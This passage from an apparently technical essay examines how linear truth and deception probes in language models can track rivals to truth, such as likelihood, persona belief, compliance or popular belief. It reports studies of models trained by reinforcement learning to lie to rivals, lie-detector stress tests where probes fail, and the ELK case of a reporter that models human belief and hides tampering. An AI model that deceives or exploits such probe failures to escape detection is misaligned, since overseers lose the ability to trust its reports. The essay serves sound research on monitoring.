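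Jayabahu's main test used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Reinforcement learning gave the model 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for lying to a rival, and penalized the reverse. After training, it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe trained on the model's last layer using only ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on new rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three runs.

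The second probe differs from a reversed copy of the first. Reversing the ally-trained probe would correct its answers on rival trials but make its answers on ally trials wrong. In the last layer of four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53–0.59, whereas a probe and its reverse have a similarity of −1.

Even when two labelings agree on every training example, a probe doesn't necessarily follow the unintended one. In the same Gemma model, probes trained on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly in the earlier layers and inverted the ranking only in the later layers. The probes also didn't invert in two other reward-trained models, scoring 0.815 in one based on Llama and 0.969 in one based on Mistral. Those two models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so their answers to rivals were right about half the time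 by chance.

Jayabahu's clearest example of the ambiguity involves a Llama model that was told to lie rather than trained to lie. Two probes were each trained on ally trials under a different wording of the instructions. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials with one of the wordings, so testing on more of these trials would not have revealed the difference between them. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

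Some of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 could come from extra data. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples, about twice as many as the other, and Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size. The true bit was also in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of it rather than a conclusion the model reached. To check this, Jayabahu made a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on both kinds of trial still recovered the bit in Gemma's later layers, but no model learned to lie reliably in this version, so it does not fully replicate the main result.

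Jayabahu also did not test how few labels would be enough. If truth and action are two fixed labelings, one correct label on a trial where they disagree is enough to choose between them. Training a new probe takes more labels, because they also have to determine its direction. Even a few may be hard to get in practice, since someone monitoring a model may not yet have caught it lying.

### Negated statements

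A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and their false counterparts could learn to check whether the city and the country belong together. That rule would be wrong about every negated statement. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but the rule would label it false because Paris and Australia don't belong together. The contrast cases are therefore statements containing "not", and the remaining cases are ordinary affirmative statements.

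*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports this test for every layer of several small models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers classified both well.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had already explained this kind of failure in 2024, using two directions in the model's activations. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $n$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

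$$t\,g + t\,n\,p$$

The vector $g$ is a general truth direction, while $p$ separates true from false affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. With only affirmative statements, $n$ is always 1 and the expression $t(g+np)$ becomes $t(g+p)$, so $g$ and $p$ cannot be distinguished from the data. If $g$ and $p$ are perpendicular, a probe pointing along $g+p$ gives negated statements a score of $t(\|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2)$. This score has the wrong sign for every negated statement if $p$ is longer than $g$. Training on both kinds of statement favors $g$, because only $g$ gives the right sign for both.

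How much this matters depends on the layer. According to *Testing the Limits*, $p$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and $g$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and his coauthors studied, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, $g$ was dominant.

Negated statements are easy to label as contrast cases because nobody has to check a new fact. A search might not need the labels, because a rule that ignores "not" gives a statement and its negation the same label, and a consistency test would reject it. The test would not reject H, however.

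### Plausible wrong answers

Another rival to truth is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. True statements are usually more probable than false ones, especially if the false ones come from swapping in a random city or name. Separating the two requires wrong answers to which the model assigns a higher probability than the right ones.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) got such answers from the models themselves. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model judge each answer against the reference. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often a given score ranked the correct answer higher.

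One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The six answers form eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by probability got three pairs right, asking the model whether each answer was true got five, and a linear probe got all eight. Testing only "Volvo" against "BMW engines" would not have shown this difference, because all three methods rank "Volvo" higher.

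The probe did better than the model's probabilities for every model and type of question tested. This is surprising because the correct answer in its training data was usually the model's default answer, while the wrong answer was randomly sampled. Truth and likelihood must have agreed on most training examples, yet the probe did not simply follow likelihood. Measuring how much it still relies on likelihood would require scoring it only on pairs where the wrong answer is more probable.

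An answer can seem plausible to a model but not to people. The answer "BMW" separates truth from likelihood, but it separates T from H only if most people would also say BMW.

### A persona's errors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob, so that Bob's answers form a rival to the correct labeling. In addition problems, Bob accepts a result if it is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so he rejects 13 + 24 = 37 and accepts 13 + 24 = 47. Asked whether a city is the capital of its region, he says yes if it is the region's largest city.

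On Alice's examples, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn either labeling. Bob's examples separate the two only some of the time, because the largest city is often the capital. Mallen and colleagues therefore scored the probes on the examples where Alice and Bob disagree. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer.

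The results are on a scale where 0% is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's own answers and 100% is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method scored 89%, and 75% when the training questions were easy and Bob's questions were hard.

These figures come from the earliest layer where a probe reaches at least 95% of its best above-chance performance on data like its training data. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels from Bob's contexts. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also inverted only in later layers, so choosing an early enough layer may sometimes make up for missing contrast cases. This is risky, though, because the polarity problem is worst in early layers.

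Adding contrast cases without labeling them can make results worse. Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and a similar PCA-based method on Alice's easy examples, using labels only to choose the sign, and each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When they trained the same methods on all the examples, including Bob's, CCS recovered 15% and the PCA method 36%.

Historical personas have more natural errors. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote statements for 15 historical personas, independently varying whether a statement is true today and whether the persona would have accepted it. One statement for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which is false, but he would probably have accepted it. They mainly compare statements like this with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have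 rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to play the personas, falsehoods that the personas believed scored 0.43. The training had raised these scores by only 0.05, so the falsehoods must already have scored well above the average false statement. One possible reason is that they were likely to appear in text, since people once wrote about the aether as fact. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Their contrast separates truth from the persona's beliefs, but it may not separate likelihood from those beliefs, because statements matched by topic and truth can still differ in likelihood.

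### Rivals that a contrast leaves in place

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes on data where truth conflicts with one of three rivals:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers and several questions answered incorrectly. This makes a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one.
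- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes someone with a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to express it.
- *Compliance.* The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. When the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs for truth with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
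|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" as replies to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Affirmative and negated statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

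Training on negated statements separates truth from polarity but not from compliance, because in ordinary conversation the true answer is also the one the user wants, whether or not the statement is negated. The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" does well on compliance, but its score of 0.000 on persona belief suggests that this is only because the probe is reversed.

The probe in the last row comes from von Klinski and colleagues. A *forced-opposite question* is a yes-no question with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The correct answer violates the instruction and is unlikely, since the models put more than 99% of the probability on the wrong one. These questions therefore separate truth from both following the instruction and being likely, while the ordinary statements supply examples on which all three agree.

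The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the researchers chose the training data with these confounders in mind. A better test is their collection of false answers from 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version, every true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt. The researchers fixed this by putting both true and false answers after the persona prompt. One probe's AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and another's fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The new probe reached 0.976, and the best of the others reached 0.901.

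One of the older probes reads a model's activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 31B, this probe was nearly perfect in all three tests of single rivals but scored 0.171 on the corrected persona data. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

The rival could also be a combination of rivals that researchers already know about. Suppose a probe adds 1 to an answer's score if it is true, 0.6 if it is likely and 0.6 if it follows instructions, and subtracts the same amounts otherwise. If truth conflicts only with likelihood and compliance plays no part, the true answer gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the false one gets −0.4, so the probe passes. It passes a test of compliance alone for the same reason. But if the true answer is both unlikely and against the instructions, as in the persona data, it gets 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the false answer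 gets 0.2, so the probe fails.

The choice of contrast also strongly affects probes for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes that differ in their training data, the layer and tokens they read, and the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used to train them. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the dataset of facts.

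### Crossing several factors

Testing rivals one at a time misses some combinations of truth and the rivals. A crossed design includes every combination, so each can vary while the others stay fixed.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used a crossed design for a rival that marks an answer true if the model itself would call it correct. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question from a model's own attempts, then asked the model whether it believed each one. Leaving out unconfident judgments gave four groups:

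| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

A probe trained on groups A and D alone could be following either truth or the model's judgment. With all four groups, Lu could estimate a direction for each from the groups' average activations $\mu$:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right], \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

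The truth direction $u$ compares right answers with wrong ones that received the same judgment. The judgment direction $v$ compares endorsed answers with rejected ones that are equally correct. Their sum is $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the direction we get from using only A and D.

In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, Lu estimated both directions on math problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. The tests used only groups B and C, where truth and judgment conflict. The judgment direction predicted judgments better than chance in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The truth direction's AUROC for predicting truth was below 0.5 in all eight, ranging from 0.167 to 0.441. It was also below 0.5 in most tests on new questions from the same domain.

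The formulas suggest how this can happen. The average difference between B and C is $\mu_B - \mu_C = u - v$, so within a domain $u$ ranks right answers higher on average only if

$$u \cdot (u - v) = \|u\|^2 - u \cdot v > 0$$

Crossing the groups does not make $u$ and $v$ perpendicular, and the inequality fails if they overlap enough. They could overlap because the groups are coarse. For example, if a model is more confident in the right answers it endorses than in the wrong ones, $u$ also partly reflects the model's confidence. Researchers can use a crossed design to reject a direction that does not track truth, but not to find one that does.

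Each added rival doubles the number of combinations, so you may want to use only some of them. The statements in the next table cross truth, popular belief and negation, assuming most people believe the usual misconceptions about bulls and lightning. The last two columns show rivals that label each statement as if it contained no negation.

| Statement | T | H | T, ignoring negation | H, ignoring negation |
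|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True | True |
| Bulls are not enraged by the color red | True | False | False | True |
| Lightning cannot strike the same place twice | False | True | True | False |
| Paris is in Australia | False | False | False | False |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | True | False | False |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice | True | False | True | False |
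| Bulls are enraged by the color red | False | True | False | True |
| Paris is not in France | False | False | True | True |

The first four statements cover every combination of truth and belief, and half of them contain a negation, but they cannot rule out a system that follows popular belief and ignores negation, because the last column matches T on all four. Adding the other four statements fixes this. Any two of the columns then agree on exactly half of the eight statements, which also rules out the reverse of each rival. Labeling all eight requires checking only four facts, because each statement's negation is also in the table.

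Statisticians call a design that uses only some of the combinations a *fractional factorial* design. It can be sensible if the combinations it can't separate from truth are implausible, but here the one it can't separate is plausible, given how early layers handle negation.

If the four labelings and their reverses are the only candidates, three labels are enough to tell them apart, which matches the lower bound of $\log_2 8 = 3$. The statements "Paris is in France", "Bulls are not enraged by the color red" and "Paris is not in Australia" give each candidate a different sequence of labels. But all three statements are true, so a labeling that marks everything true would also fit. Labeling all eight statements rules it out, even if nobody listed it as a candidate.

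The rare combinations are the hardest to collect. Finding 25 statements on which T and H disagree would take about 1,250 random draws. In two of Lu's follow-up tests, the versions that balanced the wording of the judgment question had only 13 and 4 right answers that the model rejected, too few for clear results. Writing such cases or searching for them automatically avoids the random draws, but someone still has to know the true answers, including those that most people get wrong.

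## Searching for new inputs on which the candidates disagree

To write a contrast case by hand, someone has to know what the rival labeling is. A search through a model's activations often returns probes that nobody can name, and two of them may agree on every statement in the pool. A computer can still look for new statements that separate them, because it needs only the probes' outputs. The full procedure is a loop:

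1. Choose two of the remaining candidates, $A$ and $B$.
2. Search for an input on which their outputs differ as much as possible.
3. Get the correct label for that input.
4. Discard the candidates that got it wrong, or lower their weights if the label may be mistaken, and repeat.

If $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the probabilities of "true" that the candidates give to $x$, the second step looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |p_A(x) - p_B(x)|$$

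where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that are natural and that someone can answer. In practice, $\mathcal{X}$ is the hard part to specify.

The easiest way to search is to use a bigger pool. T and H differ on 2% of the statements in the running example, so a million similar statements would contain about 20,000 on which they differ, and a computer could find them all without any labels. Generating inputs makes sense when even a large pool contains too few disagreements.

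### Exact searches in program synthesis

In program synthesis, a computer writes a program to match examples of inputs and outputs. Many programs usually fit the same few examples. A *distinguishing input* is one on which two of these programs give different outputs. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) defines a query that takes one candidate program and checks whether another behaves the same on the inputs seen so far but differently on a new input. If so, the query returns the new input with its correct output.

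Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, synthesized programs without loops, including some that manipulate individual bits, and worked out what deliberately obscured code does. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Choose, Don't Label* that such systems find a question by writing "these two programs give different outputs" as a logical formula and passing it to an SMT solver. This software looks for values that satisfy the formula and can often prove that there are none. If it finds an input, the user gives the correct output for it.

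Suppose the user's only example is that 2 should give 4. Three candidates fit it:

| Input | $2x$ | $x^2$ | $x+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the example) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

To separate $2x$ from $x^2$, the solver can return any number except 0 and 2. If it returns −1 and the user answers 1, $2x$ is ruled out, but the other two programs remain and the solver has to search again. If it returns 3, one answer is enough to separate all three programs, because their outputs all differ. An answer of 8 would show that all three are wrong (the intended program could be $2^x$). When two candidates disagree on a true-or-false label, the user's answer can't show that both are wrong, because one of them always matches it.

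The loop ends when the solver proves that no input distinguishes the remaining programs, which means they are equivalent. This is possible only for restricted kinds of program, since no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which language models reconstruct hidden functions by querying them, instead uses differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. This can reveal a difference but generally can't prove that there is none.

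Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, are simple enough for a solver to search for inputs on which the candidates disagree. *FOREST* (2020) presents a system that synthesizes them from examples, and tests it on 64 tasks based on real rules for checking web forms. Within an hour, the system found an expression matching the initial examples in 50 tasks, and it finished resolving the ambiguities in 48. It needed to question the user in 27.

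These methods depend on correct answers. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, assume that every answer to a query is correct, and note that machine learning usually has to allow for noisy labels.

### Socrates and the difficulty of the question

A solver may return an input that separates the programs perfectly but is hard for a person to work through. Barnaby and colleagues' system, Socrates, takes this into account. It describes a kind of input in words, and the user picks the right result from a few options.

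One of their examples has three programs for editing a table. The first adds a column containing the sum of the first two columns. The second does the same after removing rows that have a negative number in the first column, and the third after removing rows that have a zero there. Socrates asks about a table with two rows, whose first column contains −1 and 0:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep all rows | Two rows |
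| Remove negative numbers | One row, starting with 0 |
| Remove zeros | One row, starting with −1 |

Each answer leaves exactly one program. A table containing only positive numbers would not have separated any of them.

For a question $Q$, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidate programs and $\mathcal{H}_i$ the ones that agree with answer $i$. The aim is to maximize

$$\left(1 - \max_i \frac{|\mathcal{H}_i|}{|\mathcal{H}|}\right) - \lambda\, C(Q)$$

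The first part is the share of programs that the question is guaranteed to remove, which is two-thirds in the example. $C(Q)$ measures the question's complexity, for instance by counting its logical conditions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight simplicity gets.

Optimizing the whole question at once would take too long, so Socrates first chooses the kind of input. It scores an input by the number of pairs of programs it would separate, minus a penalty for each condition in the description. With true-or-false outputs and no penalty, this rule would choose the most even split. Socrates then groups the programs by their results, merges the groups into at most four answers of similar size, and looks for the shortest description that distinguishes each answer from the others. A language model, GPT-4o, puts the question into English.

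Choosing the input carefully reduces the number of questions. Socrates needed 4.4 on average, and about twice as many when Barnaby and colleagues had it use any condition that separated two programs. Those conditions were a third simpler, so the full method uses fewer but harder questions.

The main evaluation covered 157 tasks that involved transforming tables and JSON files, editing images, and searching for images. When every question was answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program in every task. Two competing methods found it in about 77% of the table and JSON tasks, and a third found it in 85.5% of the image tasks. These methods select questions from a fixed pool of inputs and stop when the remaining programs agree on every input in the pool. They failed mostly because those programs still disagreed on inputs outside it. This is good evidence for generating new inputs, although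 the researchers always included the intended program among the candidates.

People are less reliable than the simulated user. In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of Socrates's questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of questions that asked them to write the output for a specific input. Part of the gap may come from guessing, which is easier when a question has only a few options. Socrates permanently removes every program that conflicts with an answer. If errors are independent, the intended program therefore has about a 61% chance of remaining after four questions at the higher accuracy and a 17% chance at the lower one. Making questions easier can therefore help more than asking one fewer.

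### Controversial images

Neural networks are too complicated for an exact search of this kind, but a computer can improve an input step by step. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this to find out which image classifiers judge images most like people do. To make an image that network $A$ sees as a 7 and network $B$ sees as a 3, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase

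$$\min\{p_A(7),\ 1-p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1-p_B(7)\}$$

The score is high only if each network detects its own digit and not the other one. An image counted as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

For true-or-false candidates, the score reduces to $\min\{p_A,\ 1-p_B\}$. It stays below 0.5 when both candidates give the same label, even if their confidence differs.

In the first experiment, 30 people looked at 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair among nine networks, along with 100 ordinary images of handwritten digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit was to be present, and they could rate every digit 0%. The second experiment used seven networks that recognize animals and vehicles, with 60 people in total.

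The controversial images changed which networks best predicted people's answers. On ordinary digits, networks trained only to assign labels did better than a network that models what each digit looks like. On the full set of images, the network that models what digits look like did best. The second experiment had a similar result. In both experiments, other people's answers predicted a person's answers better than any network did.

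However, many of the images were meaningless to people. When both networks had learned only to assign labels, they often confidently classified images that looked like noise as different digits. Training one such network on images that weren't digits did not fix this. When one of the two networks modeled the images themselves, the search almost always produced a recognizable digit. The candidates, as well as the search method, therefore affect whether the search produces an image that people can label.

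An unrecognizable image is still useful for comparing networks with people, because it counts against both networks. It is much less useful for choosing between two labelings, because a labeling can be right on other inputs without making sense on meaningless ones.

### Controversial sentences

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues changed sentences by replacing one word at a time, because a sentence can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. They compared nine language models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, by asking 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter.

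For each pair of models, the search started from a natural sentence $n$ and looked for a sentence $s$ that solves

$$\min_s \log p_{\text{reject}}(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p_{\text{accept}}(s) \ge \log p_{\text{accept}}(n)$$

The search changed a sentence to make it as improbable as possible under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under the other. At each step, it picked a position and searched 29,157 words for the best replacement, stopping after eight failed attempts in a row. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" when GPT-2 was the model meant to assign the low probability, and "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling" when the roles were reversed.

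On random pairs of natural sentences, the models did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted people's choices. Many significant differences appeared when the researchers selected natural pairs on which the models disagreed, so much of the benefit was available without writing new sentences. Synthetic pairs separated the models further, and the three weakest fell far below chance.

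The constraint was supposed to keep the synthetic sentences acceptable to one model. Even so, for all nine models, people chose the original more than half the time when the model rated the synthetic sentence at least as probable. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is therefore a weak test of whether the sentence is natural, at least for models of that generation.

Ten people judged each pair, and their agreement gives some idea of how answerable the questions were:

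| Pair | Share on which at least nine of ten people agreed |
|---|---|
| Random natural sentences | 52.2% |
| Natural sentences selected for disagreement | 36.6% |
| Natural and synthetic | 67.6% |
| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% |

Selecting natural sentences on which the candidates disagreed made the questions harder for people too. People agreed more on synthetic sentences, probably because the search often left one of them visibly garbled, so high agreement alone doesn't show that a question is sensible.

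### Hypothetical behavior

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to reward models, which learn to score an agent's behavior from a user's feedback. It illustrates the problem with a runaway train. A rule that minimizes deaths and a rule against diverting the train agree when the current track has fewer people on it or when one track is empty. To tell the rules apart, someone has to ask the user about a train heading for a larger group with a smaller group on the other track.

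Their method, ReQueST, trains several reward models, four in these experiments, and generates hypothetical behavior for the user to label. One of its four kinds of query maximizes disagreement, measured by how far each model's prediction is from the group average. (With equal weights, this is the same as expected information gain.) The others look for high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and behavior unlike anything already labeled. For each score $J$, ReQueST looks for the behavior $\tau$ that maximizes

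$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ comes from a model of how the environment normally works. A larger $\lambda$ gives more realistic queries, and a smaller one gives queries that score higher on $J$.

In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner and had to avoid a trap near the opposite corner when tested. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position. Methods that drew queries only from behavior in the training environment never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. This task heavily favors generated queries. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse.

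The best value of $\lambda$ varied by task. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing digits, while the navigation task needed unrealistic queries. In a car racing game, the search produced incomprehensible videos even when $\lambda$ was high, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each video from a real frame and restrict how the scene could change.

The disagreement queries helped with digits and navigation, but in the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most. For digits, the images that maximized disagreement looked "ambiguous but coherent", so they may make poor anchors. The experiments could not show how much this ambiguity matters, because a program with access to the correct answers simulated the user and always gave a label.

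*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a game about collecting apples. During training, the agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. People spent 160 hours exploring the game to provide data for the environment model, and only 10 hours giving feedback on the generated videos. The experiment shows that people can judge generated behavior, but it does not test queries chosen for disagreement, because its queries were chosen to maximize or minimize predicted reward.

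### Applying the loop to truth-like features

Finding an activation on which two linear probes disagree is trivial. If their directions are $v$ and $w$, take

$$x = \frac{v}{\|v\|} - \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

If $\theta$ is the angle between the directions $v$ and $w$, then $v^T x = \|v\|(1-\cos\theta)$ is positive and $w^T x = -\|w\|(1-\cos\theta)$ is negative. Multiplying $x$ by a large enough number makes these products outweigh any constant terms in the probes. But perhaps no text produces this activation, or only meaningless text does.

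The formula works for any two probes that point in different directions, including two noisy copies of T. A powerful enough search over text could also find statements on which the copies disagree, by exploiting flaws in one of them. Labeling those statements would not help determine whether T or H is the intended labeling.

One safeguard is to require copies of the same labeling to agree. With two copies of each, the search would maximize

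$$\min\{p_{T_1}(x),\ p_{T_2}(x),\ 1-p_{H_1}(x),\ 1-p_{H_2}(x)\}$$

and then repeat the search with the labels reversed. A flaw in one copy is no longer enough to get a high score. This helps less if the copies share a flaw, which is likely when they all read the same layer of the same model.

Adding a term like $\lambda \log p(x)$, with probabilities from a language model, would discourage garbled text. Current language models measure fluency much better than GPT-2 does. But people repeat popular misconceptions more often than they state the unpopular truths that contradict them, so the term would tend to make the search choose misconceptions, and most of the anchors would be false. Searching for a statement together with its negation, and scoring how natural the two are as a pair, would avoid this bias.

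Fluent statements can also lack a clear answer. Probes may disagree about "Breakfast is the most important meal of the day" only because they treat vague claims differently. The labeler should be able to answer "unclear", as people in the image experiments could by giving every digit 0%. The search could also subtract a penalty for difficulty, as Socrates does, although the number of logical conditions is a poor measure of how hard a fact is to check.

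A more restrictive option is to fill templates from a reliable database. A thousand cities and 200 countries give 200,000 statements of the form "X is in Y". A computer can run every probe on all of them, so the search is exact again, and the database supplies the labels. But these statements can only separate candidates that disagree about facts in the database, and T and H may agree on nearly all of those.

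None of these experiments tested the loop on truth-like features. The programs had exact definitions, and the other studies compared image classifiers, sentence probabilities and reward models. Golan and colleagues, who did the sentence study, suggest extending the method to models that answer questions, but warn that it is harder than it seems to keep the generated sentences well formed.

The labeling method used in the two studies on controversial inputs would not carry over either. Both studies measured how well models match human judgment, so participants' answers were correct by definition. If the same participants labeled the statements that separate T from H, their majority answer would favor H.

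## Getting correct labels where people are likely to be wrong

T and H differ only on statements that most people get wrong, so choosing anchors by disagreement gives labelers the questions they are worst at. In the running example, someone who always follows common belief mislabels 20 of the 1,000 statements (2%), including every one that could separate T from H.

### How a few wrong labels count against the truth

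Real labelers would probably do somewhat better. If they were wrong on 80% of those 20 statements and right about everything else, they would mislabel 16 statements in the whole pool. Checking them on a random sample would show an error rate of about 1.6%, so assuming 5% would look cautious.

With $e = 0.05$, each label on which T and H differ multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.05 = 19$ in favor of whichever labeling it matches. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Since 20% of the labels match T and 80% match H, the average change in the log-odds of T is

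$$0.2 \times 2.94 - 0.8 \times 2.94 \approx -1.77$$

per label. Five labels will typically include one that matches T and four that match H, which makes T $19^3 = 6{,}859$ times less likely relative to H than it was at the start. There is only a 6% chance that T comes out ahead.

When each person is likely to be wrong, asking more people makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. If five people label the same statement independently and each has an 80% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 94% of the time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies survey research's distinction between systematic and random error to labeling. Averaging over more people reduces only the random error.

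Setting $e$ to 0.8 would correct the arithmetic. A label of "true" would then count as evidence that the statement is false, and the log-odds of T would rise by 0.83 per label on average. But estimating the 80% requires correct labels for some of the same statements, and if the estimate were applied to statements that people get right, their correct labels would count as evidence for the wrong answer.

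Software for finding label errors does not help much either. One common method, confident learning, flags a label when a model trained on the same set of labels gives it a low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 documents, points out that this method assumes errors are rare. In RVL-CDIP, errors were frequent and mostly went in the same direction, so the model learned them and gave the wrong labels high probabilities. If most labels on disputed statements followed H, the software could flag the few correct ones as mistakes.

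Comparing labelers with one another has a similar limitation, which Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state precisely. They consider several imperfect supervisors whose numerical labels train a "student" model. Let $f$ be the truth and $e_j$ the error of supervisor $j$, who therefore answers $g_j = f + e_j$. Adding any $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves all the answers unchanged:

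$$(f + h) + (e_j - h) = g_j$$

Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. In one example, each of two supervisors gives the same answers in two possible worlds. The best student weights the supervisors 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other, and no amount of unlabeled data shows which world is real.

Li and Cai also prove that a limited number of clean labels can settle the choice. The number needed depends on how many differences between the students remain unresolved, which is at most $m-1$ for $m$ supervisors, and not on the size of the student's internal representation. This supports using a few anchors, but the proof assumes that errors in the clean labels average out to zero on every question, which isn't true when labelers share a misconception.

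### The human simulator and the direct translator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same difficulty in a more extreme form. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

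A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* (T) converts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* (H) works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two give the same answers where people can tell what happened, but when tampering fools people, only the direct translator reports it.

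If the people labeling the training data make any systematic mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. If they make none, the two reporters fit equally well.

Christiano and colleagues discuss how accurate the labels would have to be. If the direct translator needs 10,000 training examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. With a billion examples, the rate might have to be around one in a billion. They suggest three ways to get closer to this:

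- Penalize an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be mistaken, and leave the example out if the labeler becomes unsure.
- Look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing cases, and check or discard them.

These suggestions are easier to follow with anchors than with a large training set. Each anchor has a large effect on the result, but with only five, someone can spend a week checking each one.

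Better labelers may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious ways to label examples that the human simulator would get wrong, and describe how each could fail.

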